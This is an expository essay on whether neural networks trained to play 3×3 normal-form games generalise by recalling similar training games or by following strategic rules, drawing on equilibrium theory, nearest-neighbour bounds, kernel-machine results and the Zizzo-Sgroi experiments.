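# Do trained networks solve games by recalling similar examples or by reasoning about strategies?

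## The two explanations and the games used to test them

Game theory studies situations in which one person's best choice depends on another's. Economists and computer scientists have trained artificial neural networks, programs whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers (weights), to choose actions in such situations. They show a network many games, adjust the weights until it chooses well, and then test it on games that were not in the training set, where it often chooses well too. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) trained a pair of networks on one billion random games in which each of two players has three actions. On about 130,000 new games, the pair came close to the standard game-theoretic solution in nearly every case. Memory of identical games cannot explain this. Even if we count two games as different only when a player ranks the nine outcomes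 differently, there are about 131 billion games, so a billion training games cover less than 1% of them.

The two remaining explanations are exemplar-based and rule-like generalisation. In exemplar-based generalisation, the network answers a new game by its similarity to training games, which the weights retain in some form. In rule-like generalisation, the network responds to a relation among the payoffs that holds however far the new game is from the training examples. The distinction comes from the psychology of categories, and Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) applied it to machine learning in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They describe an exemplar-based decision as one that compares the new case with known cases on many or all of its features, and a rule-based decision as one that uses only the few features that determine the answer.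 They treat the difference as one of degree. For a long time, most people expected networks to be at the exemplar end of this range. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) disputes an assumption that it says was common among both supporters and critics of neural-network models, that networks generalise only between items with features in common.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

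A normal-form game is a one-shot game given as a table that lists each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In the table below, the row player chooses T, M or B and the column player chooses L, C or R, without seeing each other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3 |
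| **M** | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| **B** | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The row player's best responses are T against L (payoff 0.9), M against C (0.8), and B against R (0.7). The column player's best responses are C against T, L against M, and R against B.

Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of decisions in which each player's decision maximises that player's expected payoff, given the decisions of the others. The only Nash equilibrium in the table is (B, R). In every other cell, at least one player would gain by switching. For example, from (T, C) the row player would switch to M, then the column player to L, the row player back to T, and the column player back to C.

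The equilibrium (B, R) is pure because neither player randomises. The example game also has two equilibria in mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. In one, the row player chooses T with probability 1/8 and M with probability 7/8, while the column player chooses L with probability 1/5 and C with probability 4/5. The row player's expected payoff is 0.66 from either T or M and 0.12 from B, so the row player can't gain by changing strategy. In the other, the row player chooses M with probability 1/5 and B with probability 4/5, while the column player chooses C with probability 5/12 and R with probability 7/12.

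A player's regret is the payoff lost by not best responding to what the opponent does. If the column player chooses R, the row player's regret is 0.4 for T, 0.5 for M and zero for B. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both players have zero regret, so researchers can use regret to measure how close a pair is to equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan divide each player's regret by the gap between that player's highest and lowest payoffs in the game, and take the larger of the two results. In games with three actions per player, their trained networks averaged less than 0.01, compared with 0.213 for players who choose every action with equal probability.

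An action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against every action of the opponent. A player can therefore discard a dominated action without predicting what the opponent will do. No action in the example game is dominated, because each is the best response to some action of the opponent. If M's payoff against C were 0.5 instead of 0.8, T would dominate M. Some games can be solved by repeatedly discarding dominated actions for both players. *Bounded-Rational Behavior by Neural Networks in Normal Form Games* (Zizzo and Sgroi, 2001), an early study of a network trained on equilibrium choices, found that this procedure left a single answer in 59% of its random 3×3 test games.

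### Naive and L2

A player can follow a rule about payoffs without following the equilibrium rule. Two simpler rules from research on how people play are relevant here.

The Naive, or level 1, rule selects the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent played at random. In the example game, the row player's averages are 0.6 for T, about 0.37 for M and about 0.33 for B, so a Naive row player chooses T. The L2, or level 2, rule selects the best response to a Naive opponent. The column player's averages are about 0.37 for L, 0.7 for C and 0.4 for R, so a Naive column player chooses C, and an L2 row player responds with M. Each rule therefore selects a different action for the row player: T for Naive, M for L2 and B for the pure equilibrium.

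Naive and L2 also use different payoffs. Naive uses only the player's own nine. When Condorelli and Furlan withheld the opponent's payoffs from their networks, the networks converged to exactly this rule, which is about the best a player can do when the opponent's payoffs are unknown and unrelated to the player's own. L2 uses all eighteen payoffs but stops after one step of prediction. *An Experimental Study of Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, 2000) defines strategic sophistication as how far a player's decisions reflect attempts to predict others' decisions, taking incentives into account. By that definition, a Naive player has none and an L2 player has a limited amount. In the example game, two L2 players would play (M, C), where the column player has a regret of 0.1.

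A network that chose M in the example game would therefore be wrong by the standard of equilibrium, but it might still be generalising by a rule, so errors alone are not evidence of copying.

### From eighteen payoffs to an action

A 3×3 game has nine cells with two payoffs each, so a network receives it as a list of eighteen numbers. In the network of Zizzo and Sgroi, each of 36 nodes in a first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers and squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1. A second hidden layer does the same to the values from the first, and two output nodes do the same again. An output of (1, 0) stands for the top row, (0, 1) for the middle row and (0, 0) for the bottom row. For the example game, then, the correct output is (0, 0). Training begins with random weights. The program computes the network's output for a game and compares it with the equilibrium action.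 An algorithm known as backpropagation then works backwards from the output layer to find how the error ε would change with each weight w, and changes the weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

Δw = −η ∂ε/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Zizzo and Sgroi repeated this step over 2,000 games, each with exactly one pure equilibrium, until the error fell below a chosen level.

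In this procedure, the network gets eighteen numbers and a two-number answer, and any weights that reproduce the answers are acceptable. The procedure doesn't explicitly include opponents or best responses. Condorelli and Furlan gave their networks no answers. Each network adjusted its weights to reduce its own squared regret against the other's strategy. That builds best response into the training signal, but it doesn't show how the trained network gets from the payoffs to a choice.

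### Copying the most similar game

To test the exemplar account, researchers need a definite version of it. The simplest is a nearest-neighbour predictor, which finds the stored example closest to the new case and returns that example's answer. Zizzo and Sgroi measured closeness by taking the difference between each payoff in the new game p and the corresponding payoff in a stored game q, squaring it, and adding up all eighteen squares:

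d(p, q) = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)², for k = 1 to 18

The predictor picks the stored game with the smallest sum and copies its equilibrium action.

Small changes in payoffs can move an equilibrium, so the method can fail even when the stored game is very similar. Suppose the memory contains a game identical to the example except that the column player gets 0.85 at (M, C) and 0.65 at (B, C), instead of 0.7 and 0.5. The sum of squared differences is only 0.045, compared with an average of 3 for two games with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But the only pure equilibrium of the stored game is (M, C), so the predictor would answer M when the equilibrium action in the example is B. The method can also treat strategically equivalent games as dissimilar. Halving every payoff in the example game leaves each player's best responses unchanged, but the halved game is at a distance of about 1.32 from the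 original, nearly thirty times as far as the stored game.

Checking whether (B, R) is an equilibrium requires only the row player's three payoffs in column R and the column player's three in row B. The other twelve payoffs can take any values without affecting the result, though they may create other equilibria. In the distance, however, all eighteen payoffs count equally. Dasgupta and colleagues draw this contrast between using a few features and using all of them.

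A nearest-neighbour predictor relies on a single memory. People who reason from experience presumably draw on more than one, and economists have a theory of how they might do it. In the case-based decision theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), a decision maker remembers cases, each consisting of a problem q, the act a chosen in it and the outcome x that followed. Facing a new problem p, the decision maker scores each act by

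U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(x)

where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which a was the chosen act, s(p, q) is the similarity of the old problem to the new one, and u(x) is the utility of the outcome. The act with the highest score wins.

Suppose a player remembers one very similar game (similarity 0.9) in which M yielded 0.8, and two less similar games (0.5 each) in which B yielded 0.7 and 0.9. Then M scores 0.72 and B scores 0.80, so the player chooses B, although copying the nearest neighbour would mean choosing M. T, which the player has never tried, scores zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, considered a default of zero for untried acts implausible in many settings, since someone choosing a house will learn something from having owned another in the same neighbourhood. They extended the theory so that similarity applies to pairs of problems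 and acts. The nearest-neighbour predictor is similar to the formula but simpler, so a network that outperforms it could still be computing something closer to the full sum.

### Predicting choices and describing a computation

Asking whether the network copies or reasons combines two questions: which account best predicts the network's choices, and which account describes the computation that produces them. Answering the first does not necessarily answer the second.

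A formula can match someone's choices without describing how they were made. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, proved that if a person's preferences among acts, taken across many possible memories, meet certain consistency conditions, then some similarity function and some utility function reproduce those preferences through a formula of this kind. Because the theorem is about choices, a person who satisfies the conditions may never have judged the similarity of anything. The same caution applies to rules. Zizzo and Sgroi wrote that their network behaves "as if capable of some strategic thinking". The words "as if" matter because L2 can predict a network's choices without one part of the network working out what a Naive opponent would do and another part responding to it.

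Researchers can study the first question by choosing games for which the two explanations predict different answers. The second requires evidence from inside the network, because programs that work differently can return the same answers. For example, one program might search the payoff table for a cell where both players are best responding, while another might look up the most similar game in a list of solved games. If the list were long enough, the two programs would agree on almost every game in an ordinary test.

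That is also why we can learn so little from a high score on randomly drawn games. Zizzo and Sgroi checked how often simple methods choose the equilibrium action in 2,000 random games with one pure equilibrium each. A player who guesses chooses it a third of the time.

| Method | Equilibrium action chosen |
|---|---|
| L2 | 88.4% |
| Naive | 67.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 62.8% |
| Row with the highest single payoff | 62.1% |

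A player who ignores the opponent's payoffs is still right two times out of three. Equilibrium actions tend to have high payoffs, so rules that pick high-payoff actions often pick the equilibrium action. Copying works fairly well because similar games often have the same equilibrium. Its 62.8% accuracy comes from a memory of 2,000 games. As more stored games fill the space that the test games come from, the closest one becomes more similar to the test game and its answer is right more often, so even a nearly perfect score could come from copying.

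A network that scores 88% may always follow L2, or it may find the equilibrium but make random errors in about one game in eight. The average score doesn't distinguish the two, because L2 and equilibrium give different moves in only about 230 of the 2,000 games. In the example game, which is one of these, a network that follows L2 would always choose M, whereas one that finds equilibria with occasional errors would usually choose B.

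## What theory says about telling similarity from rules

A predictor that copies stored answers gets better as its memory grows. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved that with an unlimited number of stored examples, the nearest-neighbour method errs at most twice as often as the best possible decision rule, which makes full use of the probabilities behind the data. In a later note, Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that in this sense the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample. The original proof put some conditions on the distribution of the data, and Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave proofs without them. Even the best rule makes mistakes if the data are noisy. If R is its error rate, called the Bayes error, the exact bound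 with two possible answers is 2R(1 − R). For example, if the best rule errs in 10% of cases, the nearest-neighbour method errs in at most 18%.

In solved games with a single pure equilibrium, the payoffs determine the answer, so the Bayes error is zero, and so is the nearest-neighbour bound of twice that error. The equilibrium action can change only where two payoffs tie, and a random game almost never has a tie. Almost every game therefore sits inside a small region of games with the same answer, and once the stored games are dense enough, the nearest one will be in that region too. No test on games from the same source can then distinguish copying the nearest game's answer from finding the equilibrium.

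### How dense the memory has to be

In practice, eighteen payoffs make a very large space. With payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each payoff adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance between two random games, which gives the average of 3 mentioned earlier. The nearest of 2,000 stored games is at a squared distance of a little under 1, which means a gap of roughly 0.23 in each payoff. That is large compared with the margins that decide equilibria. In the previous section's example game, the column player prefers R to C against B by only 0.1.

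Halving the gap takes about 2¹⁸, or 262,144, times as many games, because each of the eighteen payoffs contributes a factor of two. That would raise the number of games from 2,000 to about 524 million. This calculation ignores the edges of the payoff range, and allowing for them lowers the factor to tens of thousands. A billion games, as many as Condorelli and Furlan used in training, would still leave a gap of about 0.1 per payoff. These are rough estimates, not published results, but they show why 2,000 games and a billion games are very different cases for the copying account.

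The guarantee is also weaker for a finite memory. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* derives an upper limit on the error for a specific finite sample, which equals the earlier limit plus an extra term. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998), a review of the dispute between similarity and rules, cites a result that the number of stored cases needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features. The twelve payoffs that don't affect whether a particular cell is an equilibrium are irrelevant features, though which twelve depends on the cell.

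Researchers who want the two accounts to make different predictions can therefore store few examples, or test on games from a region with no stored examples. Cover and Hart's guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the stored ones.

### Networks as sums over training examples

A different argument for the copying account starts from how networks learn. A kernel machine is a program that compares a new case x with every training example xᵢ and adds up the results:

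y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here the kernel K measures how similar two cases are, and aᵢ is the weight of example i. The formula resembles the similarity-weighted sum in case-based decision theory. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a trained network's output can take this form whatever its architecture. He concluded that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and match new cases against it.

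The proof is short. A small correction to the weights for one training example also affects the output for other cases, to the extent that the same weights matter for both. The gradient ∇y(x) lists how much the output for x would change with each weight, so the dot product of two gradients measures this overlap. If the network minimises half the squared error, then during training its output for a new case x changes at the rate

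dy(x)/dt = Σ (yᵢ* − yᵢ) ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ)

where yᵢ* is the correct answer for example i and yᵢ is the network's current answer. Adding up these changes from the start of training to the end gives the untrained network's output for x plus one contribution from each training example. The kernel in Domingos's theorem is the dot product accumulated over the whole of training.

A network can satisfy this theorem and still learn a rule, as a very small example shows. Take a network with one weight w that multiplies its input, so that y = wx. Start with w = 0 and train it on two examples, an input of 1 with the answer 2 and an input of 2 with the answer 4. Training brings w to 2. Given the input 100, the network then returns 200, which is correct for the rule "double the input", whereas a nearest-neighbour predictor would return 4, the answer to the closest training example. The theorem still holds,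 because the 200 is the sum of 40 contributed by the first example and 160 by the second.

So a sum over training examples can be a rule that holds at any distance. The theorem covers everything a network learns by this method, including a perfect procedure for finding equilibria if it learns one, so it isn't evidence that a particular network copies. "Similarity" also has an unusual meaning here. Domingos points out that cases with very different inputs can be close in gradient space, as all the peaks of a sine wave are. For a game-playing network, two games with very different payoffs but the same pattern of best responses might also be close.

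The theorem also assumes steps so small that the weights follow a smooth path, and Domingos leaves open how well it holds otherwise. The example weights aᵢ depend on the new case x, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They note that only the rate of change of the output at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. They also extend the theorem to training with a finite number of steps, with an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes.

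How much training can change a network's kernel matters more for games. For networks of infinite width, theorists use a version called the neural tangent kernel, which stays fixed throughout training, so such a network's measure of similarity is set before it trains on any games. In a network of ordinary width, the gradients change as the weights change, so training can alter which games count as similar.

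Domingos expects networks to do badly far from their training data, as kernel methods usually do. Courtois and colleagues tested this on tasks of increasing difficulty. On simple tasks, their networks found the right function, and the kernel helped to explain how. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on shapes too different from the training shapes. The failure is evidence about those networks and that task, but it doesn't follow from the theorem alone, as the doubling network shows.

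### Can any evidence separate the two accounts?

Hahn and Chater take seriously the worry that "rule" and "similarity" are so general that each can imitate the other. A procedure for computing similarity is itself a kind of rule. In the other direction, any rule R can be turned into a measure of dissimilarity by setting

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 otherwise

If R is "find the equilibrium action", two games count as identical whenever they have the same equilibrium action. A nearest-neighbour predictor using this similarity measure would always be right if its memory held one game for each action.

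Hahn and Chater reply that D isn't a measure of similarity in any ordinary sense. They say similarity must depend on shared properties, come in degrees, and be greatest between a thing and itself. D uses one property, has no degrees, and treats a game as no more similar to itself than to any other game with the same answer. The kernel of the doubling network also fails the last requirement, since the dot product of 2 with itself is 4, but the dot product of 2 with 100 is 200.

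They distinguish rules from similarity by how a program or a mind matches a new case with stored knowledge. Someone who applies the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" checks a condition that the new animal either meets or doesn't, and that leaves out most of what is known about the animal. Someone who judges by similarity compares the new animal with particular remembered animals, using about as much detail for each, and the match can be better or worse.

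By this standard, the usual kind of network trained by backpropagation does neither. It keeps no past inputs to compare with the new one, and its weights are not descriptions that the input could match. Similar inputs do tend to produce similar outputs, but Hahn and Chater compare this to similar rocks making similar splashes in water, which involves no comparison between the rocks. They apply the same caution to rules, since Newton's laws describe how the planets move, but the planets don't move by applying those laws.

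This seems to contradict Domingos, who writes that training examples are stored together in the weights and all matched at once. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as matching. Calculating Domingos's kernel requires the weights at every moment of training, and a finished network keeps only the last set. His sum correctly describes how the training examples produced the output, but not the steps the network carries out on a new game. The claim that a network "retains" its training games can therefore be true of how it was trained without settling what it computes.

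Hahn and Chater doubt that behavioural data can distinguish all similarity theories from all rule theories, because a similarity theory's predictions come almost entirely from the choice of similarity measure, and a rule theory's from the choice of rule. Distinguishing one fully specified theory from another is easier. If a network outperforms nearest neighbour with squared payoff differences, it has outperformed only that similarity measure, and someone could always propose another.

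Hahn and Chater think that extrapolation is strong evidence against similarity. Suppose people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape, and then see a shape larger than any before. If they press for longer than they ever have, they are not repeating the response to the nearest remembered shape. But this doesn't prove that they are using a stored rule, since a one-layer network with a linear output can do the same, as the doubling network did. Similarity and rules are not the only possibilities, so evidence against one gives only limited support to the other. Hahn and Chater conclude that no single test settles the matter, but that several different tests can be persuasive if they agree.

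Tenenbaum (1999), in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, argues that judging by similarity and following a rule are special cases of one process. A Bayesian learner gives each of many hypotheses a probability, revises the probabilities as examples come in, and answers a new case by averaging the hypotheses' answers, weighted by probability. Suppose, for example, that a learner considers L2 and the equilibrium rule, among other hypotheses about how to solve games. The two agree in 88.4% of random games, so L2 fits all of the first five solved games a little more than half the time, but all of the first twenty only about 8% of the time. While many hypotheses remain, the learner's confidence falls gradually as a new case fits fewer of them, and the learner appears to judge by similarity. When one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, the answers become all-or-nothing, and the learner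 appears to follow a rule.

On this view, the same learner could seem to copy examples after a little training and follow rules after more, without any change in how it learns. Tenenbaum accepts that the distinction may still help describe the algorithms that approximate full Bayesian learning. Most of the dispute about trained networks is about their algorithms.

### A formal definition of strategic behaviour

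Deciding whether a network reasons about strategies also requires a definition of strategic behaviour. A player is usually called strategic if it forms beliefs about its opponent and acts on them. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018) object that a rule that doesn't mention beliefs may be equivalent to one that does. They therefore define strategic behaviour by what a player does across games.

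Under their definition, a strategic player is both *other responsive* and *dominance responsive*. A player is other responsive if, in at least one game, changing only the opponent's payoffs changes how the player acts. A player is dominance responsive if it always behaves differently in two games when an action that strictly dominates all others in one is strictly dominated in the other.

The example game shows which simple rules count as strategic. Suppose each of the column player's payoffs in column R rises by 0.4. A Naive row player ignores the opponent's payoffs and still chooses T, so Naive is non-strategic. An L2 row player switches from M to B because a Naive column player would now choose R. L2 also never plays a dominated action, so it is strategic.

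A player can use the opponent's payoffs and still ignore dominance. Suppose a player chooses the action that could lead to the largest total payoff for both players. Whatever the opponent does, the top row gives 3 to this player and 1 to the opponent, while the bottom row gives 1 to this player and 3 to the opponent. The top row is therefore dominant. Swapping the rows makes the top row dominated, but every cell still adds up to 4, so the player behaves identically in both games.

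Wright and Leyton-Brown generalise this example. They call a model of behaviour *elementary* if it first reduces the payoffs in each cell to a single number and then works only with those numbers. A further condition rules out encoding both payoffs in that number, for example by alternating the digits of 0.25 and 0.71 to get 0.2751. They prove that a dominance-responsive model is strategic if and only if it isn't elementary. Roughly, strategic play requires keeping track of one's own payoffs and the opponent's separately.

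This is a useful test of what information a network uses, but it doesn't separate copying from reasoning. A nearest-neighbour predictor is other responsive because its distance measure includes the opponent's payoffs, so changing them can change which game it copies. It violates the dominance condition in some games where it errs, but these become rarer as it stores more games. A large enough table of solved games would therefore be strategic in nearly every case anyone could check.

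GameNet, a network that Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown published in 2016, predicts how people play normal-form games. Its designers assumed that its "feature layers" would supply the unreflective play known as level 0, and that later layers would respond strategically to that play. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) used the definition to show that this assumption was mistaken, by proving that the feature layers can reason strategically by themselves. They gave weights that make three hidden layers respond to an opponent who goes for the highest possible payoff.

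In the example game, the calculation would go like this:

1. Find the column player's highest payoff in each column: 0.8 in L, 0.9 in C and 0.6 in R.
2. Compare these with the highest overall, 0.9, to mark column C.
3. Set the row player's payoffs to zero in every column except C, after adding a constant that keeps the remaining ones positive.
4. Turn the remaining payoffs (0.6, 0.8 and 0.1) into probabilities that favour higher payoffs. This gives about 35% for T, 43% for M and 21% for B.

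The layers can together predict the opponent's action and respond to it, although none is labeled "opponent". They use only ordinary operations for a network of this type: taking the maximum of a row or column, adding, and replacing negative numbers with zero. The proof shows what the layers can compute, but not what GameNet learned from its data.

The same researchers then built ElementaryNet, which combines the two payoffs in each cell into single numbers, such as their sum or difference, before any flexible layers can use them. They proved that it can't respond strategically, then compared it with GameNet on 26,553 choices people made in 366 games from twelve earlier studies. Without added strategic layers, ElementaryNet predicted these choices less accurately than a two-parameter model, while GameNet's feature layers alone did about as well as a five-parameter model that includes strategic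 reasoning. Once the researchers added one explicit step of responding to an opponent, ElementaryNet predicted about as well as GameNet.

The feature layers' good results suggest that they had learned some approximation of strategic play from the data. A designer's intentions for a layer don't limit what it learns in training, so a researcher who wants to rule this out has to design the network so that those layers can't learn strategic play.

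### Players who learn from similar games

The theory so far uses similarity to predict a correct answer that someone else has supplied. Economists have also studied players who learn from similar games, an idea LiCalzi introduced in *Fictitious Play By Cases* (1995). In ordinary fictitious play, a player meets the same game repeatedly and best responds to how often the opponent has chosen each action. In LiCalzi's model, the game changes from round to round. Only experience with similar past games affects the current choice, as *Neural network models of learning and categorization in multigame experiments* (Marchiori and Warglien, 2011) explains.

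*Contagion through learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2008) derives a prediction from this kind of learning that differs from equilibrium theory's. Its main example is a game in which two players each decide whether to invest. A player who stays out always gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other invests too, and θ − 1 otherwise.

The number θ changes at random from round to round, and both players see it. Investing is dominant if θ is above 1, and not investing is dominant if θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, there are two pure equilibria, one in which both players invest and one in which neither does, and equilibrium theory alone doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Players who repeat one such game can settle on either, depending on how they start.

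Players who learn from similar games end up with only one outcome. Suppose they treat all past games within 0.1 of the current θ as equally relevant, and have learned to invest whenever θ is above 1. When θ is 0.95, the relevant games run from 0.85 to 1.05, and the opponent invested in the quarter of them where θ was above 1. A player who expects the opponent to invest with probability 1/4 will earn 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2 on average by investing, and so invests. By the same calculation, investment spreads down to a θ of about 0.92. Players then see opponents invest at these lower values, so investment spreads further. Not investing spreads upwards from 0 in the same way.

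In the long run, both players invest when θ is above 1/2 and don't invest when it is below, whatever they did at first. At θ = 1/2, a player who expects the opponent to invest half the time earns nothing on average from investing. Steiner and Stewart proved this long-run result for the limit in which players learn only from games very close to the current one. The threshold also depends on the similarity measure. It would be 0.7 if players gave 70% of the weight to games with a lower θ than the current one. Researchers can look for this dependence, because a player who simply finds equilibria has no reason to change behaviour when the similarity measure changes.

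The result also shows that copying can easily look like reasoning. An observer would see two players following a simple rule, "invest if θ is above 1/2". Steiner and Stewart proved that the players eventually behave as if they had repeatedly eliminated dominated strategies in a related game, in which each player believes that their own view of θ is slightly inaccurate. Yet in one version of the model, the players only average the payoffs that each action earned or would have earned in similar rounds, and may not know that they have an opponent.

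There is some evidence that people learn in this way. Pape and Guilfoos, in *Estimating case-based learning*, found that a case-based model explained experimental choices better than two other learning models, including choices they had not used to fit it. But people do not judge which games are similar simply by comparing payoffs. Marchiori and Warglien gave 64 students sequences of 120 games, made by multiplying the payoffs of two basic 2×2 games by random constants and shuffling the results. Half the students played game A mixed with game B, and the other half played game A mixed with game C. Choices in the A games did not differ significantly between the groups, and Marchiori and Warglien concluded that the students had recognised the two types of game and treated them separately.

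Measuring similarity by squared payoff differences would have grouped the games badly. By that measure, game A multiplied by 10 is closer to game C multiplied by 10 than to game A multiplied by 14, and such a difference in scale was typical in the experiment. If the students were relying on similar games, they were probably using a measure of similarity that ignores scale and so already reflects something about a game's strategic structure.

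## Comparing a network's choices with those of a nearest-neighbour predictor

Zizzo and Sgroi directly tested whether their networks were copying answers from similar games. They supplied a nearest-neighbour predictor with the same 2,000 solved games that the networks had trained on, gave both 2,000 new games, and counted how often their answers matched. The working paper came out in 2001, and a journal version, *Learning to play 3×3 games* (Sgroi and Zizzo, 2009), followed.

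### Training and scoring

All payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and every game in training and in the main test had exactly one pure equilibrium. Zizzo and Sgroi used the equilibrium action as the correct answer because it would be a newcomer's best response among people who always play their equilibrium actions. During training, the program drew games at random from the 2,000, with repeats allowed. It checked the error every 100 games and stopped when the error fell below 0.1, 0.05 or 0.02, depending on the run.

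The researchers trained the network 360 times, using thirty random seeds for each combination of three learning rates and four settings for momentum (which carries part of each weight change over into the next). Varying the learning rate and momentum changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points. The main analysis therefore uses thirty networks with the same settings and training games, which differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training games.

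A network's answer is a pair of numbers, which counts as a choice of top, middle or bottom if it is close enough to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), respectively. Zizzo and Sgroi used tolerances of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5, and both numbers had to be within the tolerance of the correct values. For example, if the correct answer is (1, 0), an output of (0.9, 0.2) fails at 0.05 but passes at 0.25. A tolerance of 0.5 amounts to rounding each number to 0 or 1.

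| Training stopped at an error of | Equilibrium action, tolerance 0.05 | Equilibrium action, tolerance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| 0.02 | 66.7% | 80.0% |

Longer training made the outputs more definite, but the networks still got one game in five wrong after rounding. Two random numbers would pass the loosest test about a quarter of the time.

The study's best-known result is the 60% figure. Sgroi and Zizzo (2007), in *Neural networks and bounded rationality*, emphasised its similarity to people's performance in the laboratory, and the working paper cites an experiment in which people chose the equilibrium action 59.6% of the time in 3×3 games. But the network's 60% comes from the strictest tolerance and the shortest training. People in an experiment pick an action, so the rounded figure of 80% is the fairer comparison. Human results also vary with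 the games. Spiliopoulos (2009), in *Neural networks as a learning paradigm for general normal form games*, cites another experiment in which people chose the equilibrium action 79.6% of the time in 3×3 games with one pure equilibrium. The match at 60% is therefore weak evidence that networks and people play alike.

### Which method matches the networks' choices

Zizzo and Sgroi compared the thirty networks' choices with the equilibrium action and with the answers of eight simpler methods. These are the results for the equilibrium action and four of those methods:

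| Method | Matches the networks, tolerance 0.05 | Matches the networks, tolerance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 76.4% | 85.0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 66.5% | 80.4% |
| Naive | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 51.5% | 63.0% |
| Row with the highest single payoff | 49.8% | 60.8% |

At the strict tolerance, the nearest-neighbour predictor matched the networks' choices in 51.5% of games, but it found the equilibrium in 62.8%. Zizzo and Sgroi concluded that, at least with a training set of this size, the network does not simply reason from past examples.

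The comparison between 51.5% and 62.8% is slightly biased against nearest neighbour. At a tolerance of 0.05, an indefinite output such as (0.6, 0.3) counts as a mismatch for every method, but the equilibrium is always a definite action. Rounding raises the match to 63.0%, almost the same as nearest neighbour's rate of finding the equilibrium.

Nearest neighbour copies a wrong answer, one other than the equilibrium action, in 744 of the 2,000 games. A network that copied its nearest training game would choose the same wrong answer in all 744. An average network chose the equilibrium action in about 1,608 of the 2,000 games and the nearest neighbour's answer in about 1,259. Games in which nearest neighbour is right count equally towards both totals, so the difference of about 350 comes from the 744 games in which it is wrong. In those games, the network therefore chose the equilibrium action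 at least about 350 times and the copied wrong answer at most about 200 times (27%).

By the same arithmetic, L2 is the only one of the three methods that predicts the networks' choices better than the equilibrium does in the games where the two differ. L2 and the equilibrium differ in about 230 games, and an average network matched L2 in about 90 more games than it matched the equilibrium. So in those 230 games, the network matched L2 at least about 90 times and the equilibrium at most about 70 times. Naive does no better than nearest neighbour on this test, since the network matched it in at most about 31% of the 660 games where it differs from the equilibrium.

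### Allowing for chance agreement

The overall match rates are harder to interpret, because two methods that often find the equilibrium will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. Zizzo and Sgroi did not correct for this. One way to do so is to calculate how often a network and a method would agree by chance, given how often each finds the equilibrium.

Let p be the share of games in which the network finds the equilibrium, and q the share for the other method. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong and pick the same wrong action. Each game has two wrong actions, so if mistakes fall evenly between them, two wrong answers match half the time:

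expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2

The rounded answers suit this calculation because nearly all of them represent a definite action. For the nearest-neighbour predictor, p is 0.804 and q is 0.628, so the network and the predictor would both be right in 50.5% of games and make the same mistake in 3.6%, a total of 54.1%.

| Method | Expected agreement | Observed agreement | Excess, in percentage points | Highest possible agreement |
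|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 72% | 85% | 13 | 92% |
| Naive | 57% | 68% | 11 | 87% |
| Nearest neighbour | 54% | 63% | 9 | 82% |

L2 is 22 points ahead of nearest neighbour in the raw figures, but only 4 points ahead after the correction. Most of its apparent advantage comes from how often it finds the equilibrium.

However, the excess in points understates L2's lead. A method that is right in 88% of games can't agree more than 92% of the time with a network that is right in 80%, so L2's agreement could exceed the expected level by only about 20 points. Its actual excess was 65% of the maximum possible, compared with 36% for Naive and 31% for nearest neighbour, so L2 is still the best description of the network's choices.

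An excess of 9 points does not prove that the networks copied anything either, because some games may be easy for both methods. Suppose that in half the games the network always finds the equilibrium and nearest neighbour finds it 93% of the time, while in the other half the rates are 61% and 33%. Even if their choices were unrelated within each half, the two methods would agree in 63% of all games, the observed figure.

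That would be a very steep difference in difficulty. The clearest difference in Zizzo and Sgroi's results is between games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding dominated actions and the remaining games. The networks chose the equilibrium action 86% of the time after rounding in the first group, and the figure for the second works out at about 72%. A difference of that size would explain only part of the excess, but games also differ in other ways, such as how much better the best response is than the alternatives. Shared difficulty probably has an effect, but its size is unknown.

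### What predicts the networks' errors

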